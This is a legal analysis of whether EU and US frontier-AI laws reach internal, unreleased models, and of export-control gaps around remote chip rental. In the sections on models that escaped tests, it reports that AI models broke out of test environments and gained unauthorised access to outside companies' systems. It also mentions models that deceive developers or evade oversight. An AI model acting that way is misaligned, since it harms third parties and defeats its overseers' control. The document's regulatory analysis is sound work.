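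A company can also argue that its internal model isn't a general-purpose AI model. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In the Chinese commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), Zhang Ying reads this exclusion together with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", and concludes that the model duties start only when a model is placed on the market, so a model that stays in the laboratory falls outside them.

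A regulator could answer that "before" implies a later release, so the exclusion covers prototypes of future products but not a model the company never intends to sell. But this would achieve little by itself, because the permanently internal model would then be a general-purpose model under the Act that nobody had placed on the market.

The exclusion is also limited to research, development and prototyping. A company that uses its model to answer staff questions about holiday pay isn't doing any of these. Recital 97 is narrower still, because it excludes only models used for the "sole purpose" of such work. The article omits "sole", so a company that uses its model for both research and office work would rely on the article's wording.

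### Recital 97 and the company's own systems

The most important argument for covering internal models comes from the sentence in recital 97 about a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system. The model "should be considered to be placed on the market" not only when the provider markets the system but also when the system is "put into service". Pistillo uses the words about putting into service to build an argument in four steps:

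1. A model is of little use to staff until the company connects it to other software, such as an interface, tools and access to files. The result is an AI system.
2. By giving that system to its staff in the Union, the company puts it into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, the company has then placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

Kwon and Casper adopt this reasoning and conclude that it would cover most general-purpose models that companies use internally. It would not cover a model that nobody had built into a system, but a company would have few uses for such a model.

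The next part of the recital supports them. It says that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If internal use never counted as placing on the market, there would be no need to exempt some of it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines seem to follow the recital, because their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes", presumably those that the recital doesn't exempt.

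A model that summarises minutes of meetings would normally be exempt under the recital. One that monitors employees or screens job applicants would not be exempt, because it affects their rights. Models that help to build a company's products are harder to classify. A software company could argue that its model is convenient but not essential, since it could write its code without AI, as all such companies once did. That argument is difficult to make once the model writes 90% of the code. A laboratory that uses an internal model to create training data for its next commercial model also seems to be using it for something essential to a product, even if the product doesn't exist yet.

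The recital's sentence about integration can also be read more narrowly. It begins with "the provider of a general-purpose AI model", and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. It ends by saying that the duties for models should "continue to apply" alongside those for systems, which implies that they already applied. On this reading, the drafters had in mind a company that sells a model and also builds it into a product, and they wanted to clarify that the rules on systems don't replace the rules on models.

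But if the model was already on the market, there was no reason to say that it "should be considered" to be there. The drafting is loose, since each reading makes some of the words unnecessary. A court would have to decide how much legal effect the sentence can have, given the articles it is supposed to explain.

### Can a recital supply the missing verb?

Under the Court of Justice's case law, a recital can help to interpret a rule but can't add one. For a product that outsiders use, recital 97 only helps to interpret how far the word "supply" extends. Someone who uses a search engine that runs on the company's own model benefits from the model, and a court can say that the company has supplied it to them.

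No one outside the company uses an internal system, so to treat the model as being on the market, a court would have to let "putting into service" trigger the duties that apply to models. Article 2(1)(a) and the definition of a provider both use that verb only for systems, and the EU did not add an equivalent for models to either provision when it amended the Act in July 2026.

Pistillo suggests, more speculatively, that the drafters may have left the verb out because recital 97 had already dealt with the point. If so, they put a rule in the wrong part of the law. That would explain the omission, but it wouldn't give the recital any more legal force.

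Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would conflict with the Act's purpose, because the Act would still cover internal systems that use weaker, specialised models but not the ones most likely to cause serious harm. This overstates the problem a little, since "putting into service" would still cover the systems and only the model duties would no longer apply. But those duties address systemic risk, so the result would still be hard to reconcile with a law meant to control that risk.

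The Court of Justice has sometimes filled a gap like this, as it did for delayed air passengers in *Sturgeon*. It could do so here if the dispute were about, for example, whether a company had to assess the risks of an internal model. A fine would be harder to justify, because *Könecke* requires a clear and unambiguous legal basis for a penalty. A large developer would struggle to claim surprise, since both the recital and the guidelines mention internal processes. Its better argument would be that a recital isn't a legal basis for a fine, even if it gave the company clear warning.

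Even if recital 97 has the full effect Pistillo claims, it applies only if the company has put the system into service. If the company keeps the system in its American offices, the first two steps of the argument don't bring the system within the Act.

### When is internal work only research?

Two exemptions may apply even if internal use is otherwise covered. One is Article 2(6), which exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Pistillo reads this narrowly, as covering only a model that the company made for science and uses for nothing else. Under Recital 25, any other system used for research remains subject to the Act, so a commercial chatbot doesn't become exempt when a scientist uses it.

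It is less clear whether building better AI counts as scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Scientific research under REACH takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up or improving a production process.

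Applied to AI, this would exempt small experiments whose aim is to understand models. Pistillo's example of scientific research is training a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that researchers can study it and test ways of detecting it. Finding ways to make training more efficient on the company's chips would be product-oriented. Kwon and Casper similarly think a company shouldn't be able to use the exemption for a system that speeds up the development of its commercial models.

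The comparison with chemicals has limits, which Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, is enormous and plainly scientific. EU data protection law also supports the opposite view. One of its recitals gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded research, and an AI company would certainly cite it. Recital 25 of the AI Act is a better guide than chemicals law or data protection law, because it belongs to the Act itself and the contrast it draws would be pointless if all corporate research were scientific. It is still hard to apply, because an experiment intended to explain how models learn may end up improving the next product, and the company knows far more about its intentions than a regulator does.

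Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work *on* a model before anyone starts using it, but not work staff later do *with* it. For example, an engineer who checks whether a new model can fix software bugs is testing it, but once the engineers rely on it to fix the company's bugs, they are using it.

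The line between testing and use is harder to draw for an internal model than for a toaster because, as Kwon and Casper observe, the model can move gradually from experiments to daily work, with no one moment that counts as deployment. The company can keep training it and giving it new tools throughout, so the exemption would never end if every stage counted as testing.

### Models that escaped from tests

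In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

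The model duties are supposed to prevent these kinds of harm. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and "cyber offense", according to Fortune (2026). But the companies were testing the models, and the OpenAI model that did the most was not on sale.

Andrš argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. Andrš considers this especially important for AI systems that could create new versions of themselves without human help, because a company would often use such systems internally. Recital 97 gives the argument some support, but the argument is weak for a security test. If the company hasn't given the model to its staff for ordinary work, it can say that it was still testing the model and hadn't put any system into service.

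Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as something a developer does deliberately to collect data about an AI system. A model's accidental escape from a closed test doesn't fit that description well, though a regulator might argue that it counts if the model breaks into a real company's computers.

### Does the company already sell another version?

The regulator has a much stronger case if the company already markets another version of the same model. The Commission treats versions from the same main training run as one model. If OpenAI's internal research model came from the same run as a model it sells in the Union, the internal model counts as already on the market. Article 2(8) doesn't help the company then, because the test didn't take place "prior to" the model's release.

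If the internal model came from a separate training run, it is a different model, and OpenAI hasn't placed it on the market by selling another one. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's reporting rules might not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. If a model already on the EU market takes part in a break-in, its provider can also have a duty to report the incident, even if an internal model did more.

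| Model in internal use | Do the duties for models apply? |
|---|---|
| New version of a model already on sale in the Union, from the same training run | Yes, including during tests |
| Model from a new run that the company plans to sell in the Union | Yes in the Commission's view, but Article 2(8) gives the company a defence |
| Model from a new run that staff in the Union use for essential work | Only if recital 97 can extend the Act |
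| Model from a new run that the company uses only for tests or scientific research | Probably not |

The second row depends on a duty applying before the event that triggers it. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which in its view begins with the large pre-training run and ends when the provider retires the model. Article 55(1)(b) supports this, because it requires providers to deal with risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models.

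Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice agree to continue developing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Pistillo warns that these duties cover what a provider must do before releasing a model that falls under the Act, and don't settle whether the Act covers a model that the company will never release.

Duties that cover a model before its release can be reconciled with the phrase "placing on the market" in two ways. On the first reading, they bind a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to sell. Regulators could then act while the danger exists, but they would have to prove what the company intended, and Article 2(8) seems to exempt much of the activity before release. On the second reading, a developer becomes answerable for the model's whole history once it places the model on the market. This fits the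 wording better, but a developer whose model causes an accident during testing could cancel the release and never become answerable for the accident under these rules.

Article 55(1)(b) also gives the companies an argument. It lists development, placing on the market and use separately, which suggests that using a model isn't a way of placing it on the market. But a regulator could argue from the plural "models" in the same provision that a company providing one model with systemic risk must assess the risks from every such model it develops, including those it never places on the market. The plural is weak support for this reading, since the Act generally imposes these duties model by model.

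Regulators may not know enough about a model to tell which row of the table applies. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories of the code must give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, the Commission mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Signatories must report serious incidents throughout the model's life, so the Commission could learn about an accident without having known what the model could do.

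Kwon and Casper identify a similar weakness in the duty to update a report when a model changes materially. The provider decides which changes are material. If it retrains an internal model every week and adds a new tool every month, each change may look minor even though the combined change is large.

### The Commission's response

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Within a month, according to Huxiu, it had confirmed sending its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. The requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

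It also appears to think that the duty to report incidents can apply during testing. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May, when OpenAI's models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers contend that, because of its research exemption, the Act does not apply to the companies' testing.

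On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission had also asked whether the models had hit any organisations in the EU. That information would help the Commission because Article 55(1)(b) concerns risks "at Union level" and Hugging Face is an American company.

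In a case about risk assessment, the Commission could avoid the hardest question, which is whether an internal model has been placed on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers because they sell models in the Union, so the Commission could say that they failed to deal with risks from developing those models. The lawyers' objection is weak if the model in the test was a version of one on sale, but much stronger if it came from a separate training run.

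OpenAI could also defend itself on timing. The duties had applied since August 2025, but its models broke into Hugging Face before the Commission could impose fines. Under the legality principle, a company can object to a penalty that wasn't available when it acted. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August, when the power to impose fines began.

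The Commission's powers to have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled would be of little use anyway against a model that never left the company. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs, but he too spoke of recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

Requiring the company to change how it works would be more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had dealt with the safety problems. Pandit also expects companies to reply that they have shut down that model and now use another. If the replacement comes from a new training run and stays inside the company, the regulator has to establish again that the Act applies.

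## Do American laws built on the word "deploy" leave the same gaps?

Under California's frontier AI law, a company takes on duties by training a large enough model, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. This avoids much of the difficulty European law has with internal models. But the duty to publish a report on each model depends on the verb "deploy", which New York and Illinois have copied.

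California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

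Congress has passed nothing comparable. Policy Soup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* (2025) lists a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal as still in committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred a newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, to two committees on 23 July 2026. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Available for use

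SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to "a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The same words appear in the introduced version of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and in the Illinois Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

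The best European argument against covering API access has little force here, because a company can make something available for use without supplying it, as a taxi firm does with its cars. An API customer uses the model and usually combines it with other software. Someone who downloads the weights can do both, and can also copy and modify the model. The list joins these four purposes with "or", so any one of them is enough.

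A developer could argue that only a person who holds the weights has the *model* available, and that an API customer has only its outputs. The wording makes this difficult, because it lists "use" as an alternative to "copying". The argument would also exempt most of the leading commercial models. In SB 53's findings, the legislature credits the major developers with publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but calls for mandatory reporting, and several of those developers sell their best models only as hosted services.

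The definition doesn't require any sale, payment or other commercial activity, so a non-profit that publishes weights has deployed the model, even if nobody downloads them. New York does exempt accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Bell, the shopkeeper, would have lost under this wording, because a priced knife in a shop window is available to customers whether or not he has made an offer.

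One oddity of the European law remains. The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a *new* frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. If a company sells API access for a year and then publishes the same weights, the model is neither new nor modified, so the company apparently owes no second report. A large developer must also have a framework that covers reviewing its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy". A regulator could argue that publishing the weights is another such decision, because it makes the model available for copying for the first time.

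The state laws don't define "third party". They define "affiliate" as a company under common control with another, but they use the term to add up a corporate group's revenue. As in Europe, a lawyer could therefore argue that a subsidiary using its parent's model is a third party. A court would probably call that internal use, though legislators could have settled the question with one more clause.

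### Access for testers

The California and New York laws do not count access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" as deployment. An outside laboratory can therefore test a model for dangerous abilities before the developer publishes anything.

This exception gives a clearer answer than the AI Act does for a preview such as Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their own software. They may have sent back useful comments, but evaluating the model was hardly the primary purpose. On those facts, Anthropic deployed the model when the first partner got access, even though the public could not use it.

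Illinois adds "researching" to the exception. Grammatically, the research must be on the model itself, so using it to study proteins doesn't qualify. But a developer that published weights under a research-only licence could argue that its primary purpose was to let people study the model, so it hadn't deployed it. In California, the developer would have to describe the same release as evaluation, which is harder if thousands of strangers can download the files. The word was presumably added to help academics, but it may have opened a small gap for open-weight releases.

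### "Outside the custody of the developer"

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a developer deploys an advanced AI system if it acts to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" the system "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes releasing an open-source system. It would also cover a developer that releases open weights under a restrictive licence and argues that they aren't open-source, because the developer has still released them.

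API access is less certain than it should be, since the words about custody could describe either of two things:

- If they describe the *access*, a customer in Ohio who uses the model over a network has access from outside the developer's custody, and the developer has deployed it.
- If they describe the *system*, a hosted model never leaves the developer's custody, so selling API access isn't deployment.

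The broader reading is better because "otherwise provide access" would add little to "release" and "sell" if the system always had to leave the developer's hands, and "access" is the ordinary word for what an API customer buys. But the bill sets fines of at least $1 million a day, so a developer would certainly argue for the narrower reading and invoke the rule of lenity. Kwon and Casper paraphrase the ban as applying "only when systems leave developer custody". They are discussing internal systems, not APIs, but a hosting company's lawyer could still quote them.

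The bill has no exception for testers, and giving an outside evaluator access looks like deployment. But the ban covers only deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer could argue that a safety test isn't such a use. The developer could also avoid the problem by taking part in the government's evaluation programme, which the bill makes a condition of deployment.

### The FRONTIER Act's version

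*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, returns to the state formula. Part (A) of its definition of "deploy" covers making a frontier model available "in interstate or foreign commerce to a third party" for the same four purposes, which includes both hosted access and published weights. A developer that gives its weights away might argue that no commerce is involved, but this would probably fail because American courts have long read "interstate commerce" very broadly. Part (A) has no exception for testers.

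### States where "deploy" means "use"

Other American drafters have used "deploy" differently. A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly defines deploying a high-risk AI system as using it to make a consequential decision, or as a substantial factor in making one. Examples include decisions about loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. Under this definition, a bank that buys access to a system and uses it to refuse a mortgage has deployed it, but the company that built the system and sold the access has not.

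Colorado's 2024 AI Act also defined "deploy" as using a high-risk system. The state's legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect.

"Deploy" has no settled legal meaning, unlike "offer for sale" in 1960. A court therefore can't assume that legislators knew what the word meant in the general law, and has to rely on each statute's own definition. The table applies these definitions to a developer that trains a model.

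| Law or bill | API access | Published weights | Access for testers only | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deployed | Deployed | Not deployed | Not deployed |
| New York RAISE Act | Deployed | Deployed | Not deployed | Not deployed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Deployed | Deployed, unless the purpose is research on the model | Not deployed | Not deployed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably deployed | Deployed | Probably deployed | Not deployed |
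| FRONTIER Act, part (A) | Deployed | Deployed | Deployed, on these words alone | Not deployed, on these words alone |
| Rhode Island bill | Not deployed by the developer | Not deployed by the developer | Not deployed | Deployed, if the system helps to make a consequential decision |

Internal use would be a large gap in the state laws if "deploy" were their only trigger.

### Duties that begin with training

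In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using, or intending to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Illinois definition is similar. These laws can therefore cover a company from the day it begins a training run. A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

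SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, also defined the models it covered by their training. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 1047 describes a threshold of $100 million in training costs and a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 still defines developers by what they train, but it does not require the main public disclosure until deployment.

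| Duty under SB 53 | Trigger | Can it apply to a model nobody has deployed? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Being a large frontier developer that uses its models internally | Yes |
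| Report critical safety incidents | Discovering an incident | Yes |

New York and Illinois go further, in that no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state, wholly or partly, without a current disclosure statement on file. "Develop" covers training and "operate" covers running the model for the company's own staff, so together the three verbs leave very little out. But in New York, the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners, its offices and its contacts.

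The New York bill's ban covers operating a model "in whole or in part" in the state, but its paragraph on penalties mentions only operating one "in part" there. On a literal reading, a company that operated a model entirely in New York would owe no penalty. A court would almost certainly treat this as a drafting error, since no legislator could have wanted that result. The penalty is also only $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment, so a large developer would have little reason to litigate.

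Under the New York State Senate's bill, RAISE also applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer in San Francisco that sells API access to a business in Manhattan has presumably deployed the model partly in New York. If only the developer's staff in California use the model, RAISE doesn't apply. If one employee in Manhattan logs in, the answer depends on whether a model operates where the servers are or where the user is, and the bill doesn't define "operating".

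**Whose computing power counts?** The state laws add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. If a company trains a model with 8×10²⁵ operations and later uses another 3×10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10²⁶, which is over the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model. The total is the same if one company does the original training and publishes the weights, and another does the reinforcement learning. But the California and New York definitions count the computing power "the person has used", and neither company has used 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, neither is a frontier developer, and the second company can deploy the model without a transparency report.

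Companies that only pass on or host somebody else's model are outside the laws too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that this exclusion extends to businesses using models through an API. A website that re-uploads published weights makes a model available to third parties, so the verb covers what it does, but the duty belongs to someone else. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is wider because it counts anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system as a covered developer, however little computing the modification used.

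### Internal use by name

All three state laws expressly mention internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of these assessments every three months, unless a different schedule applies. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so even weights that are stored but unused can be relevant.

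An earlier draft of California's bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of that disclosure among the changes to the bill. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries instead. Because legislators chose to remove the requirement, anyone asking a court to interpret "deploy" broadly enough to make companies publish reports on internal models would have a very weak case.

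Kwon and Casper compared the California and New York laws with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill before Illinois acted. They call the two state laws the most explicit attempts to deal with internal use, but find several weaknesses. For example, developers must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff have used the model, how many of them use it, how many systems it is connected to, or how much the company relies on its work. A company could run a model for months and maintain that its use was not yet extensive.

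As in Europe, the company also decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Because the quarterly documents are summaries, officials don't see the underlying test results and can't check them independently. New York's filing requirement, unlike California's law, at least lets the state know which developers exist, but not which models they are running.

Illinois has since answered part of this criticism. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year, give it access to unredacted material and publish the report with appropriate redactions. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, including those on internal use, so somebody outside the company will see more than a summary. But the drafters were still thinking mainly of released models. The company must keep each audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5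 years", which doesn't fit a purely internal model because it is never deployed.

Zhang Ying takes a similar view of the state laws in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), a commentary on unreleased models. Zhang notes that Illinois names development as a trigger but still ties the main disclosures to deployment, so it controls training indirectly, through internal risk assessments and audits.

The incident rules apply to internal models, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in doesn't appear to have hurt anyone. California could rely instead on a provision about models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but it would have to prove both the deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act omits the injury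 requirement and counts any "[l]oss of control" of a frontier model. For accidents inside a laboratory, whether a law requires injury matters more than how it defines "deploy".

### Can the federal bill fine a company for an internal model?

Kwon and Casper are most critical of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It requires every covered developer to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. These duties can apply before training begins, because a covered developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". But the system must be for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and Kwon and Casper think using it to automate a company's own research would only arguably qualify.

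The official text doesn't support their further conclusion that, because the bill's ban applies to deployment, it has no enforcement mechanism for systems used only inside a company. Section 4(c) sets the same minimum fine, $1 million a day, for violating either the ban or the duty to participate. A company that refused to take part could therefore be fined without having deployed anything.

Kwon and Casper's underlying worry is still sound. They warn that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of the bill and go undetected unless an employee spoke up. The department can request materials only from developers it knows about, and the bill doesn't require developers to register. A model that never leaves the company also attracts no customers, reviews or complaints.

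### What Congress might replace

The state definitions may not last. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that both the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate nationwide.

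The FRONTIER Act would classify developers by revenue and spending as well as by model. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the top tier requires revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of qualifying spending. The summary also defines catastrophic risk by what the model contributes to, without the state laws' list of development, storage, use and deployment, which leaves fewer verbs whose meaning could be disputed.

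According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model's release or usage only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The word "usage" could be important, because a power to block only releases would not cover a model that the company doesn't plan to release. According to Hashim, the draft also has provisions on containment failures and on AI that automates AI research, both of which can arise before release.

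But the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. Hashim therefore thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised changes. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

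## Where has a law's wording already let AI conduct escape, and how was it repaired?

For years, American export law stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but let them rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in third countries, such as Malaysia. The US government did not consider this an export to China. The United States had still not fully closed this gap in early December 2026. Britain has found a similar gap in its rules for online services, while China chose to leave some conduct out of its rules on generative AI.

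### Renting the chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Reexport means sending an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a single foreign country. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), these controls apply to commodities, software and technology. The president has delegated the power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department.

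BIS decided that renting out computing power was none of these things. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009 concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It treated software similarly. A company exports a program if it lets people abroad download it, but not if it lets them use the program on an American server, provided they receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The High Court later made almost the same distinction between downloads and hosted access in *Getty*.

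The opinion mattered much more once BIS began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022. Companies set up data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East and sold Chinese customers access to them. The basic arrangement was lawful, but Freshfields warns that these businesses faced some legal risks, since remote access to controlled *technology* can be an export and Americans who support certain activities may need a licence.

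Buying chips is different because the restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS guidance confirmed in June 2026 that a licence was still required to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to receive the chips, but it could rent identical ones from a nearby data centre.

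This gap came from a narrow reading of the verbs by BIS, the agency that enforced them, rather than by a court as in *Fisher v Bell*. Companies had relied on that reading since 2009. Even if BIS could have reversed its opinion, it would have had trouble punishing anyone for what they did while the opinion stood.

When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a bill in December 2025, they said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that adversaries could "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy".

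The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced in June 2026 with John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The reports would give the government more information about who was renting chips, but the bill wouldn't make renting them unlawful.

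BIS had also begun to restrict remote access through licences for the chip sales it did control. Under conditions published in January in the Federal Register (2026), the final recipient of certain chips must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. These conditions apply only to sales that need a licence, so a data centre that could buy its chips without one did not have to meet them.

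### Adding "remote access" to the list

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item, over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location.

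The definition of remote access doesn't depend on whether the user and the chips are in different countries. A Chinese company's employee on a visa in Boston who uses chips in Virginia has remote access to them. An American citizen who uses those chips from Shanghai does not, at least on the definition's plain words, unless the access is really the employer's.

It also covers any "item", which includes software and technology as well as chips. If BIS decided to control a model's weights, this verb could let it control API access to the model too, because an API customer uses the weights over a network without receiving them. The bill's sponsors are interested in chips, though, and the bill doesn't require BIS to go further.

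The definition is also unclear about whose negligence counts, which someone will eventually have to decide if the bill passes in this form. It covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", and those words seem to describe the foreign person's state of mind, though it is hard to imagine someone using a thousand chips negligently. The drafters were probably thinking of a cloud company that doesn't check its customers. Freshfields takes the phrase to concern knowledge that remote access is happening.

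The bill wouldn't restrict anything until BIS chose the items, countries and users in later regulations. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the government must also first determine that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. A congressional summary reproduced by Congress Docket, possibly of an earlier version, describes a power for the Commerce Department to add "any other form of access" by regulation. With that power, the department could have extended the verb whenever a new way of using chips appeared.

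The Senate's version may also have a gap. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A repair that names one kind of service can miss later kinds, just as "offers for sale" did not cover displaying goods in a shop window.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, that restricts remote access but adds no new verb. Moolenaar welcomed it as a step towards closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

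The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still regulates exports, reexports and transfers, and it does not make selling remote access an export. But a company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

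Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local customers, then takes on a Chinese customer two years later. No chips are shipped at that point, so BIS relies on the third verb, "transfer". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control applies if a permitted use later changes to providing Chinese customers with access above the threshold. A change in end use can therefore be an in-country transfer even if the chip stays in its rack.

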